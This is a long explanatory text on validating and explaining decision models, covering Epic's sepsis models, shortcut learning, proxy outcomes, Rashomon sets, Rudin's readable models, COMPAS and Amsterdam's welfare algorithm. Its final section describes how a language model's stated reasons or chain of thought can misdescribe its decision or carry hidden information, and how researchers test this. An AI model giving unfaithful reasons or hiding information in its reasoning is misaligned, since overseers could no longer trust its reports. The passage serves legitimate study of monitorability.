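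At the threshold the team used, the model raised alerts in 6,971 of the 38,455 stays, or 18%. It flagged 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis and missed the other 1,709, or 67%. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient. Clinicians had given antibiotics promptly in most of the sepsis cases the model flagged, and it flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received them promptly.

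Epic replied that the team had chosen a low threshold and that a higher one would suit doctors and nurses better, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have missed more cases than the 67% it already missed. The AUC would not have changed.

The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. A later study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals found AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* explains that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people. Patel and colleagues pooled the independent results and found an AUC of 0.65.

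In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses boosted trees instead of logistic regression and can be adjusted to each hospital's own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version outperformed the old one at every site. But to flag 60% of sepsis cases, one site needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. At these thresholds, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

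These figures also depend on how one counts. Tuttle and colleagues first used a common method that takes one score per stay. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours beforehand, and for everyone else, the highest of the whole stay. Doctors on a ward can't choose scores this way, because they don't know when sepsis will begin. The researchers therefore also checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed a score within eight hours. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each correct one rose from 6 to 24. The Boston hospitals had not adjusted the model to their own patients, which may explain part of the drop. When Wong and colleagues judged individual scores over a 12-hour window, the AUC at their four sites was 0.75 to 0.85.

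Success at four sites doesn't guarantee success at a fifth, or at the same sites in later years. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool that American courts use in deciding whom to detain before trial, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues report that some places using it have less than a tenth of the rate of violent reoffending in its training data, so its risk thresholds lead those courts to detain too many people. One reason to monitor a model after launch is that using it can change the results by which people later judge it. For example, an alert may prompt a doctor to order tests.

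### People unlike anyone in the training data

A model's average performance over thousands of patients or borrowers doesn't show a loan officer whether the training data included anyone like the current applicant. *Should Machine Learning Models Report to Us When They Are Clueless?* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2022) proposes that software check this for every decision. If each borrower in the training data is a dot on a chart of late payments against length of credit history, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the dots. It has an equivalent for any number of features. If a new applicant falls outside the hull, the model has to extrapolate, and the software can report which features put her there.

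In a standard data set of adult incomes, about half of the test cases required some extrapolation. One was a highly educated woman from Thailand who worked as a manager in the United States but had a low income, and the training data contained nobody close to her. In a set of more than a million patient records from the American veterans' health system, about 15% of cases required extrapolation. Yousefzadeh and Cao argue that the person affected has a right to know about it, and they propose adding a duty to disclose it to Article 13 of the EU's AI Act. They don't want to prohibit extrapolation, since experts may find it justified in some cases.

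Other researchers have found that with more than 100 features, practically every new case lies outside the hull, so a warning would appear for everybody and be useless. Yousefzadeh and Cao answer that many applications use only 10 to 50 features. But even a warning for half of all applicants would be hard to act on, so how far a case lies outside the hull probably matters more than whether it does. Being inside the hull doesn't guarantee a good fit either. If all past borrowers were under 30 or over 60, a 45-year-old would be inside the hull even though the lender had never dealt with anyone her age.

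Simpler warnings can be more practical. For example, Epic advises hospitals to ignore the new sepsis model's scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases there catches only about 42% of the total.

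### High scores from shortcuts

A model can do well on held-out data by relying on a shortcut, a pattern that correlates with the outcome in the training data but has little to do with what the model is supposed to recognise. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) lists several medical examples. In one, a system for diagnosing hip fractures relied mainly on patient traits and hospital procedures, almost regardless of the X-ray. In another, a surgeon's ink marks on the skin influenced a system for recognising melanoma.

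Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a shortcut in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*. They trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. About a third of the images from one system showed pneumonia, but only about 1% of those from the other did, so a network could predict the diagnosis fairly well by identifying which system an image came from. The network's AUC was 0.93 on held-out images from the same two systems, but 0.82 on images from a third.

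The researchers then trained a separate network to identify the hospital system, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. They used heat maps, a kind of feature attribution that colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the output. The heat maps highlighted the corners of the images and, in some X-rays, a metal token that technicians place beside the patient.

These heat maps suggested a possible shortcut, but they could show only that the images contained clues to their origin, not that the pneumonia network had used them. A further experiment gave stronger evidence that the shortcut mattered. When the researchers chose training images so that pneumonia was equally common in both systems, the network did about as well at the third system as on the held-out images. When they made pneumonia ten times as common in one system as in the other, the AUC on held-out images rose,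 but the improvement did not carry over to the third system.

The first sepsis model apparently had a shortcut too. It used antibiotic orders as a feature, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test on 77,000 patients. The AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 with only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with only those from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model was therefore most accurate after doctors had begun to suspect an infection, when they no longer needed the warning. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that the data encode the clinicians' suspicions.

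An explanation could have helped early here. A doctor who saw "antibiotics ordered" among the main reasons for a high score would have had grounds to ask when the model produced its warnings. The second version does much better at predicting sepsis before clinicians suspect it. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign of that suspicion, its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

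### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

All these tests treat the recorded outcome as the truth, but it is often only a measurable proxy for what people care about. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their records show who was arrested, which also depends on where the police patrol. Employers want good staff but may have only sales figures, which don't record whether someone is polite to customers or helps colleagues.

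Wang, Kapoor and colleagues discuss ImpactPro, a program from the American company Optum that helps select patients for extra care. Its purpose was to find people with great medical needs, but its developers trained it to predict health costs. People with poor access to care can be very ill and have low costs, so the program could predict costs perfectly and still miss them. A faithful explanation would then give the reasons for the low cost prediction, not reasons to think the patient is healthy.

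A proxy also explains much of the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the 2021 study, says that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and services. Epic also dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis doctors would notice, and when. Singh considers Epic's definition imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, though he doesn't call its analysis wrong.

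The newer studies use a better definition of sepsis, but it does not remove the problem. It requires evidence of organ trouble together with orders for cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated doesn't count as a case. If the model also missed that patient, its prediction would count as correct. The best available check is for doctors to review patient records by hand, which is too slow for 227,091 encounters but feasible for a sample.

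More data of the same kind can't fix a bad proxy, so it is best to examine the prediction target before building a model. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) turns the social-science idea of validity into questions for developers about whether the prediction task is legitimate.

### Outcomes that may not be predictable

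Sometimes no model does well. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports one such case, the Fragile Families Challenge. In it, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes, including school grades, material hardship and eviction, for American children and their families when the children were 15. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine.

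The best predictions of grades and hardship had an R² of about 0.2 on held-out families, so they were only a little better than predicting the average for everyone. For the other four outcomes, the best R² was about 0.05. A simple regression with four variables chosen by the organisers did almost as well as the best entries.

With so many teams and methods, poor modelling is unlikely to be the main reason. The surveys may have missed important causes, or chance may play a large part in what happens to a family over six years. Even a model that fits well may therefore predict little, and most of its predictions will be near the average. An explanation of one prediction may be correct about the small difference the features make, but it leaves out most of what will decide the person's future.

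Wang, Kapoor and colleagues draw a political conclusion from such limits. They coin the term "predictive optimization" for the use of machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about that person based on the prediction. They examine eight prominent examples from lending, hiring, criminal justice and other fields, including COMPAS, which American courts use to assess defendants. According to research they cite, COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and a formula with two features was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which had access to 137.

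They add that even an accurate prediction may lead to a bad decision. A court that sets higher bail because it expects a defendant to reoffend may make reoffending more likely. They also object to unequal error rates, the lack of ways to contest decisions, and incentives to game the system. They think these problems are hard to fix by redesigning the software, so such systems should count as illegitimate unless their developers can show why the systems are not harmful.

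Defenders of prediction say the alternatives are worse. Johnson and Zhang, whom Wang, Kapoor and colleagues discuss, prefer predictions to traditional bureaucratic rules because officials often choose such rules by intuition and never test them. Human judgement is also inconsistent. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) accepts that statistical rules outperform human judgement if one judges predictions by their average results. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that some decisions need only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain, but not what causes rain.

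Wang, Kapoor and colleagues reply that they found no real policy problem as simple as the umbrella example, and that formulas people can work out by hand often predict about as well as machine learning. The second point doesn't support avoiding prediction altogether, since those formulas also predict. Nor can a loan officer foresee a borrower's divorce any better than a model can. The limits of prediction count against any method of sorting people by weak forecasts, so the argument against prediction is strongest where an institution can do without a forecast. A court can send every defendant a reminder of the hearing instead of detaining those it expects not to appear. An agency with too few places on a programme could hold a lottery, an option that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) considers. A lender, however, still has to judge somehow who will repay.

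### How good is good enough

No single AUC or error rate is good enough for every purpose. For most of the uses they studied, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues found no agreement on what performance is acceptable or how to weigh false positives against false negatives. They criticise researchers who reported AUCs of 0.68 to 0.81 for the hiring company HireVue and stated, without evidence, that an AUC above 0.60 shows a model can separate two groups fairly well. The first sepsis model's AUC at Michigan was also above that threshold.

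A more useful approach is to work out what the errors cost. The lender's threshold of 20% implies that a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns. Among people with exactly that risk of default, four repay for each one who defaults, so lending to them breaks even at that ratio. If a default costs nine times what a repaid loan earns, the threshold should be 10%.

The same reasoning applies to the Michigan figures. Checking every patient with an alert would have found 843 cases at the price of 6,128 unnecessary checks, or about 7 per case. Checking everyone else as well would have found the other 1,709 cases, at about 17 unnecessary checks each. The alerts were therefore worth following only for a hospital that would accept more than 7 unnecessary checks to find a case but not more than 17. Below that range it should have ignored them, and above it, it should have checked everybody.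 Decision curve analysis, which *Predicting sepsis prognosis using deep learning with routine biomarkers* uses to evaluate another sepsis model, extends this kind of calculation to a range of thresholds. If *p* is the lowest risk at which staff would act, and *n* the number of patients, the measure is

net benefit = (correct alerts − false alerts × *p*/(1 − *p*)) / *n*

This calculation counts every case found as a gain, although clinicians find many cases without help. If an alert is useful only for the 183 patients who had not received antibiotics promptly, then for every such patient it flagged, the model also raised about 37 alerts that changed nothing. Current practice is therefore the fairest comparison. For a lender, that is the old scorecard or the loan officers' own decisions on similar applications.

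A model can do better in such a comparison without being good in absolute terms. The second version of Epic's model raises many false alarms, but it is clearly an improvement for the more than 100 health care organisations that, according to the company, were still using the first version in August 2025. Wong and colleagues did not study whether the second version reduces deaths. Testing that would require comparing patients whose doctors receive the alerts with similar patients whose doctors don't.

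## Equally accurate models and the case for readable ones

Different models often perform about equally well in tests of fit. A lender that compares a logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees on its held-out loans may find that all three make about the same number of mistakes. But the choice of model may change which applicants the lender refuses and what reasons it gives them, and the test results aren't enough to make that choice.

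The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model that does nearly as well as the best one:

Rashomon set = {*f* in *F* : error(*f*) ≤ lowest error in *F* + ε}

Here *F* is a family of models, such as all decision trees with at most ten leaves, and ε is the difference the analyst will ignore. For instance, if the lender measures an error rate of 18% on 10,000 loans, chance typically moves that rate by about 0.4 percentage points, so a smaller difference may mean little.

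Several models can be equally accurate when features are correlated. Suppose the income that past borrowers declared almost always matched their bank deposits. A model that used only declared income would then predict as well as one that used only deposits or any mixture of the two. SHAP would correctly show that the first model does not use deposits and the second does not use declared income. The models would give different predictions for a freelancer who declares €50,000 but has so far received €30,000, and the data on past borrowers would include too few people like her to show which model is right.

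### Ten models, ten explanations

Wang and colleagues measured how much explanations vary among models of similar accuracy. For each of their 81 artificial data sets, they took the ten best models, whose accuracies were within 3 percentage points of one another, and ranked each model's features by the average size of their Shapley values. In one data set with 20 features, a feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. But on average, a feature's highest and lowest ranks differed by about 10% of the number of features, or two places out of 20.

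Real data can produce similar disagreements. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six models on 5,964 shipments of medical supplies to predict whether each went by air. The models' accuracies ranged from 83.3% to 86.8%, but two models typically shared only about three of their top five features. Logistic regression relied heavily on the destination country, while the tree-based models relied more on quantity, price and weight. Removing the five features that SHAP ranked highest changed the predictions about four times as much as removing five at random, so the explanations reflected real differences between the models, not just faults in SHAP.

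Models may still rank the same feature as most important. Mahdian, Ender and Pardy (2026), in *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning*, trained 21 models on 96 experiments in making very thin fibres. Every model ranked solution concentration first, but the rankings of the other three features differed between models.

Wang and colleagues propose using such disagreement as a warning. They checked whether explanations were more accurate when the ten models agreed, and the table shows the correlations across data sets. "Ranking" and "direction" refer to the strength and direction scores from their accuracy experiment.

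| What the ten models agreed on | SHAP, ranking | SHAP, direction | LIME, ranking | LIME, direction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Importance of features | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Predictions | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

When the models agreed on which features were important, their rankings were usually close to the truth. Agreement was a much weaker guide to whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction, which matters more to an applicant who wants to know what to change. Models can also agree and be wrong because they learned from the same flawed records. If only one of the lender's branches recorded late payments carefully, for example, all ten models may exaggerate the importance of late payments.

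### Combining models before explaining them

Wang and colleagues tried to solve the problem by averaging the ten explanations. This improved SHAP's directions somewhat, but some explanations were still badly wrong.

Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, recommend averaging the models' predictions first and then explaining the combined model. They mainly studied a measure of importance that compares a model with another one trained without the feature. The more the error rises without the feature, the more important it is. If researchers average ten such scores, each score still contains the error of an individual model. A combined model usually predicts better, so its score tends to be closer to the truth. Under simplifying assumptions, and apart from sampling noise, the relationship is

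error of the combined model's score = error of the average score × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*B*]

where *B* is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between their outputs. With ten models and a correlation of 0.6, combining them first cuts the error to 64% of what it would otherwise be. If the models always give the same output, combining them gains nothing.

Paillard and colleagues also tested the idea on 46,382 people in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, by predicting body mass index from blood proteins. Ten models had an average R² of 0.54, and the combined model had an R² of 0.62. Two insulin-related proteins were clearly important in the combined model, but their importance scores averaged across the ten models were hard to distinguish from zero. For some other measures, including permutation importance, it made little difference whether the models were combined before measuring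 importance or their scores were averaged afterwards.

This advice suits researchers who want to learn about the world. A lender that used one of the ten models to refuse someone a loan still has to explain that model. It could use the combined model instead, but then nobody could read the formula directly.

### When another model would have said yes

An applicant may learn that a lender refused her because of a factor that an equally good model would have ignored. Suppose two models each refuse 2,000 of the 10,000 held-out borrowers and would earn the lender the same profit. They refuse 1,700 of the same people, but each also refuses 300 whom the other would accept.

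Because the profits are equal, the 300 people whom only A refuses must include as many defaulters as the 300 whom only B refuses, say 60 each, so neither group is riskier than the other. A lender that uses A can truthfully tell someone in the first group which factors lowered her score, but it has much less basis for telling her that she is a worse risk than the people it approved in her place.

The laws described earlier concern the model the lender used, and none of them clearly requires the lender to tell her about the other model. In Europe, the disagreement between the two models could help her contest a fully automated refusal, but she would first have to find out about it.

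An applicant can't reasonably claim the benefit of whichever model favours her. A Rashomon set may contain tens of thousands of models, so many applicants could find one that would approve them. A lender also has good reason to apply one rule to everybody. But consistency doesn't make the choice between two equally accurate models less arbitrary, and the consequences are worse if every lender buys its scores from the same agency. An applicant refused because of that choice can try another lender, but this is little help if the other lender uses the same model.

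A modest duty seems fair, such as requiring the lender to choose a few good models in advance and send the cases on which they disagree to an officer who can ask for more information. In the example, the officer would review 600 of the 10,000 files. The lender could even approve all 600, since 20% of them would default and its loans break even at that rate.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin argues that when many models do equally well, an organisation can choose one that people can read. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) starts from the premise that a post hoc explanation can't match the original model everywhere. If the explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and readers can't tell which cases those are.

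A second model can also match the first one's predictions without explaining how the first one makes them. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A second model could imitate its predictions fairly well using race, and someone might then wrongly tell a defendant that the first model had used his race against him. Rudin would therefore call such imitations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

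This argument is strong against any simple model that stands in for a complicated one, but weaker against a limited claim that can be checked by querying the complicated model, such as "you would have passed with no late payments". Rudin objects that such claims don't help a decision-maker who has information from outside the database. For example, a loan officer who knows that an applicant has just inherited money can't use them to work out how much to adjust the applicant's score.

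Rudin argues that a readable model of similar accuracy probably exists when outcomes are noisy, meaning partly due to chance. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains that complex models tend to overfit noisy data, so analysts switch to simpler families of models, in which a larger share of the models is about as good as the best.

Another argument is geometrical. If many functions close to a complicated curve predict equally well, some of them are probably smoother than the curve. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) formalizes this and gives conditions under which a large Rashomon set guarantees that a simpler, accurate model exists. One condition is that the simpler family of models can approximate the complex one well, which is not true for every problem. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests training many different types of model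 as a practical test. If they perform similarly, the Rashomon set is probably large.

Somebody still has to find the readable model. One method looks for the set of if-then rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if that rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best set of rules can take enormous computation, and older methods, which add one condition at a time, may use 200 conditions when five would be enough. Rudin and her colleagues wrote a program, CORELS, that avoids most of the search. It found the best list of rules for a set of Florida criminal records in under a minute.

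Rudin came to this view while predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Using readable models improved accuracy far more than changing the algorithm did, because the team and the power engineers could see what was wrong with the data and correct it.

A readable model removes the risk that a separate explanation will misdescribe it, but it may still fit the data poorly. It is also only one member of the Rashomon set, so its explanation of why people default is one of many. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts this and recommends that people who want to understand the data-generating process use methods that don't depend on any single model.

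### How to read an additive model

Rudin's idea of a readable model includes more than straight lines. A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

*z* = *b* + *f*₁(x₁) + *f*₂(x₂) + *f*₃(x₃) + …

The same formula as in logistic regression turns the sum into a probability. Suppose a lender using such a model receives this application:

| Term | Applicant's value | Points |
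|---|---:|---:|
| Starting value | – | −3.0 |
| Debt ratio | 55% | +0.7 |
| Late payments | 2 | +1.1 |
| Average age of accounts | 2 years | +0.3 |
| Total | | −0.9 |

Her estimated risk of default is 29%, so a lender with a 20% threshold refuses her. To see what would change the decision, she can follow one curve at a time. If the debt curve is at +0.1 for a ratio of 39%, paying down her debt to that ratio would reduce the estimate to 18% and get her the loan. If the curve for the age of accounts falls to zero at four years, waiting until her accounts are that old would reduce the estimate only to 23%.

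The curves can change slope to fit the data. The late-payment curve, for example, might rise steeply up to the second late payment and then flatten. Rudin gives the example of age in predicting crime. The risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, but a linear model has to change the score by the same amount for every year.

Some additive models also include terms for pairs of features, which makes them more accurate but harder to read. The formula used earlier to demonstrate explanation tools, x₁² + x₂ − 5x₁x₂, can serve as an example. The applicant who paid late 10% of the time and had a record length of 0.9 scored 0.46. Here are two correct ways to break down that score:

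| Term | Formula as written | Each term centred on its average |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting value | 0 | −0.417 |
| Late payments | +0.010 | +0.677 |
| Record length | +0.900 | −0.600 |
| Both together | −0.450 | +0.800 |
| Total | 0.460 | 0.460 |

Under the same model, the length of her record counts for her in one column and against her in the other. To learn what a longer record would do, she has to read both the term for record length and the term for the two features together. A model with dozens of curves and pairs may be open to inspection in principle but still too complex for an applicant, or even a loan officer, to understand.

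### Asthma and pneumonia

In the pneumonia model from the first section, asthma lowered the predicted risk of death, apparently because patients with asthma had been treated aggressively. Richard Caruana and colleagues (2015) built the model as a sum of terms that each depend on one or two features, which let them see the problem by reading a single term.

In the 1990s, researchers trained a neural network on the data, and it predicted better than logistic regression. Another team member, using a method that produces readable rules, found the rule that asthma lowers risk. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern. The researchers decided not to use the network on patients because it might also have learned dangerous patterns that nobody had found. Two decades later, the additive model was about as accurate as a random forest, and doctors could inspect every term.

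A partial dependence curve might also have revealed the asthma effect in the neural network, so the case doesn't show that only a readable model could expose it. With the additive model, though, readers could be sure that the curves and pairwise interactions they saw were the whole calculation.

To recognise the mistake, doctors also needed to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. If the curve for a less familiar feature had been misleading, they might have taken it for a discovery. Fixing the model isn't simple either. Setting the asthma term to zero would be a guess, because the records don't show what happens to asthmatic patients who receive ordinary care. Retraining the model without asthma could make the problem worse, because other features might pick up the same effect and make it harder to see.

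### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, the court tool from the previous section, is a commercial product that estimates a defendant's risk of being arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a higher score, based on a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, criminal record and later offences.

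Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, rejected the accusation of bias. It said a higher-risk rating meant the same for both groups, because similar shares of the Black and white defendants who received one reoffended. It attributed the difference in false alarms to the higher rate of recorded reoffending among Black defendants. Both sets of figures can be correct, because when the recorded rates differ, a score generally can't mean the same for both groups and also produce equal rates of false alarms.

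The 45% figure also depends on how ProPublica adjusted for age. Its model put defendants into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. A score based only on age might give 7 points to a 26-year-old and 3 to a 44-year-old. If three-quarters of the Black defendants in the middle band are 26 and the rest are 44, their average is 6. If the proportions are reversed for white defendants, their average is 4. An analyst comparing defendants within that band would then find a 2-point racial gap, even though the score ignores race.

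Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker (2020) argued in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that something similar had happened with COMPAS. They partly reconstructed COMPAS from its published scores and found that its dependence on age was not linear, although its creator had said it was. When they subtracted a curved age effect, they no longer needed race to account for the scores, apart from its correlation with age and criminal history. ProPublica's model therefore can't establish that COMPAS uses race, though COMPAS may still use it. The finding about false alarms still stands because it doesn't depend on the age adjustment.

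If Northpointe had published the COMPAS formula, nobody would have had to guess how it used age. According to Rudin, the COMPAS documentation suggests that people could read the model if it weren't a trade secret. Secrecy also hides ordinary mistakes. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information, and if staff enter 1% of them incorrectly, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error. Judges also may not realise that the score leaves out the seriousness of the current charge.

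For comparison, CORELS produced this model from the Broward County data. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

The rule list predicts no arrest for everyone else, and its rates of correct and false alarms are similar to those of COMPAS. The similarity reflects poorly on COMPAS, whose accuracy was unimpressive in the studies described earlier. But a 19-year-old man with no criminal record can see that the rules count him as a risk only because of his age and sex, and his lawyer can argue that this is unjust. Being able to read the rules doesn't settle whether they are fair. Rudin, Wang and Coker found that even a model based on age alone was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's standard.

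### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to do what advocates of readable models recommend, as the newsroom Lighthouse Reports describes in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025). The city's Smart Check model flagged welfare applications for possible investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home, so a false alarm could harm applicants even if they eventually received the money.

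The city chose an explainable boosting machine, an additive model of the kind used in the pneumonia research. It had 15 features, which did not include sex, nationality or ethnic background, and it flagged applications with a score above 0.56. The first version had these results:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
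| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose to equalise the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It weighted past cases differently in training, depending on whether the applicants had Western nationality. On test data, this nearly removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, though full-time parents did worse than before by one measure.

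The city then tried the revised model on real applications in the summer of 2023. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The city had hoped for fewer investigations that found more problems, but the number of investigations mostly rose and the share that found a problem hardly changed. The city abandoned the project in November 2023.

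Some of the causes lay in the training data. More than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas staff normally flagged about 7% of applicants. This probably explains why the model flagged too many people, a problem that a higher threshold could have corrected. The labels also depended partly on the judgement of individual staff. Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain why the bias changed direction.

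An additive model's curves can't show that its training labels are unreliable or how often it wrongly flags women. The city and the journalists discovered the failure by comparing flags with investigation results for each group. The case shows why a readable model needs the same tests as any other, but it doesn't count against readability, because an opaque model trained on the same data could have failed in the same way.

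Claims made before testing can also remain published after the results are in. The city's entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use. Yet the text, last changed in September 2025, still says that the model can judge better than a staff member which applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* reports that the city consulted a council of welfare recipients, which sharply criticised the project. Explaining the formula could not resolve the objections of people who opposed the city using such a system on them at all.

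### Where readable models fall behind

Rudin's argument from noise applies to outcomes that are partly a matter of chance, such as whether a borrower will repay. It doesn't cover tasks like recognising a chair in a photograph, where the label is certain but depends on millions of pixels in a complicated way. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes labels determined by a complicated function without noise as an exception to the usual path towards simpler models. Large neural networks dominate work on images and language, and Rudin does not claim that a short list of rules could replace them.

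In *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) designed a neural network that is partly readable. It calculates a separate set of weights for each image, then multiplies the pixels by those weights and adds up the results to make its prediction. A person can inspect the weights, but the part of the network that calculates them is still complicated. In a test on artificial pictures of shapes, one version classified accurately even though its weights picked out the relevant shapes hardly better than chance. Changes to the design corrected this, but results on simple shapes don't show that the method would be reliable for medical scans.

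Credit and welfare records are usually tables of named features, where readable models have a better chance of matching the accuracy of complex ones. In recent studies, however, the simplest readable models were still less accurate. In the freight study, logistic regression was right 84.3% of the time and a random forest 86.8%, so logistic regression made about 30 more mistakes on the 1,193 shipments in each test. In the fibre experiments, the best tree-based models had an R² near 0.9, while linear models did only moderately well.

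Neither study tested a generalised additive model or an optimised list of rules, so these gaps show the accuracy lost by using a linear model, not by using readable models in general. Rudin says that small additive models and decision trees are enough for most noisy problems, but she advocates these methods and has developed many of them. A few studies aren't enough to predict how large the gap will be for a particular lender. Even a small gap may matter if the extra mistakes are expensive or mainly affect one group.

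Rudin has proposed that governments ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs equally well. Companies would have reason to resist, since it is hard to charge customers per use for a model made of three published rules. A milder proposal would let an organisation use an opaque model but require it to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. A lender, for example, would have to make a serious attempt at a readable model and test it on its own loans before claiming that it needed a more complicated one.

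## Decisions by language models and the reasons they state

An employer can give a large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models, a job advertisement and a résumé and ask whether to interview the applicant. The model needs no records of past hires, because its developer has trained it on large amounts of text. Unlike a scorecard or random forest, it can also write a fluent paragraph of reasons. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect that many organisations use such models for hiring without adapting them to the task.

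### Reasons as a second output

A language model produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. For each token, it runs all the text so far through billions of numerical parameters and picks a likely continuation. If an employer asks for a decision about a job applicant and then for reasons, the "no" comes from one calculation and the sentence "she lacks management experience" comes from later ones. The software keeps no readable record of what produced the "no", so the stated reason is not copied from one. The reason may be accurate, but someone has to test whether it describes how the model decided.

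The Dutch data protection authority gives an arithmetic example, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026). A model that gives 3 as the square root of 9 may explain that 3 times 3 is 9. This explanation justifies the answer but doesn't describe how the model produced it.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. Because each token depends on the text before it, this reasoning can influence the answer, whereas a rationale written afterwards can't. But the reasoning may still misdescribe the calculation. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three ways this can happen:

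- The prompt alone may have settled the answer, so the reasoning only justifies it.
- The model may need the extra text to complete its calculation, but the words don't describe that calculation.
- The exact wording may carry hidden information that an ordinary reader can't see.

Researchers can look for these faults by altering the model's stated reasoning. If they insert mistakes and the answer stays the same, the reasoning probably didn't affect it. If they reword the reasoning without changing its meaning and the answers get worse, the answers depended partly on the exact wording.

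### Planting a cue

The most common test of faithfulness plants a cue in the prompt. Suppose an employer adds the line "our director recommended this applicant" to 1,000 résumés that a model has rejected. The model now accepts 200 of them, and its stated reasons mention the director in 50 of those 200 cases. Its score is 25%:

faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasons mention the cue / all changed answers

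The other 800 résumés don't count, because reasons have no need to mention a cue that made no difference.

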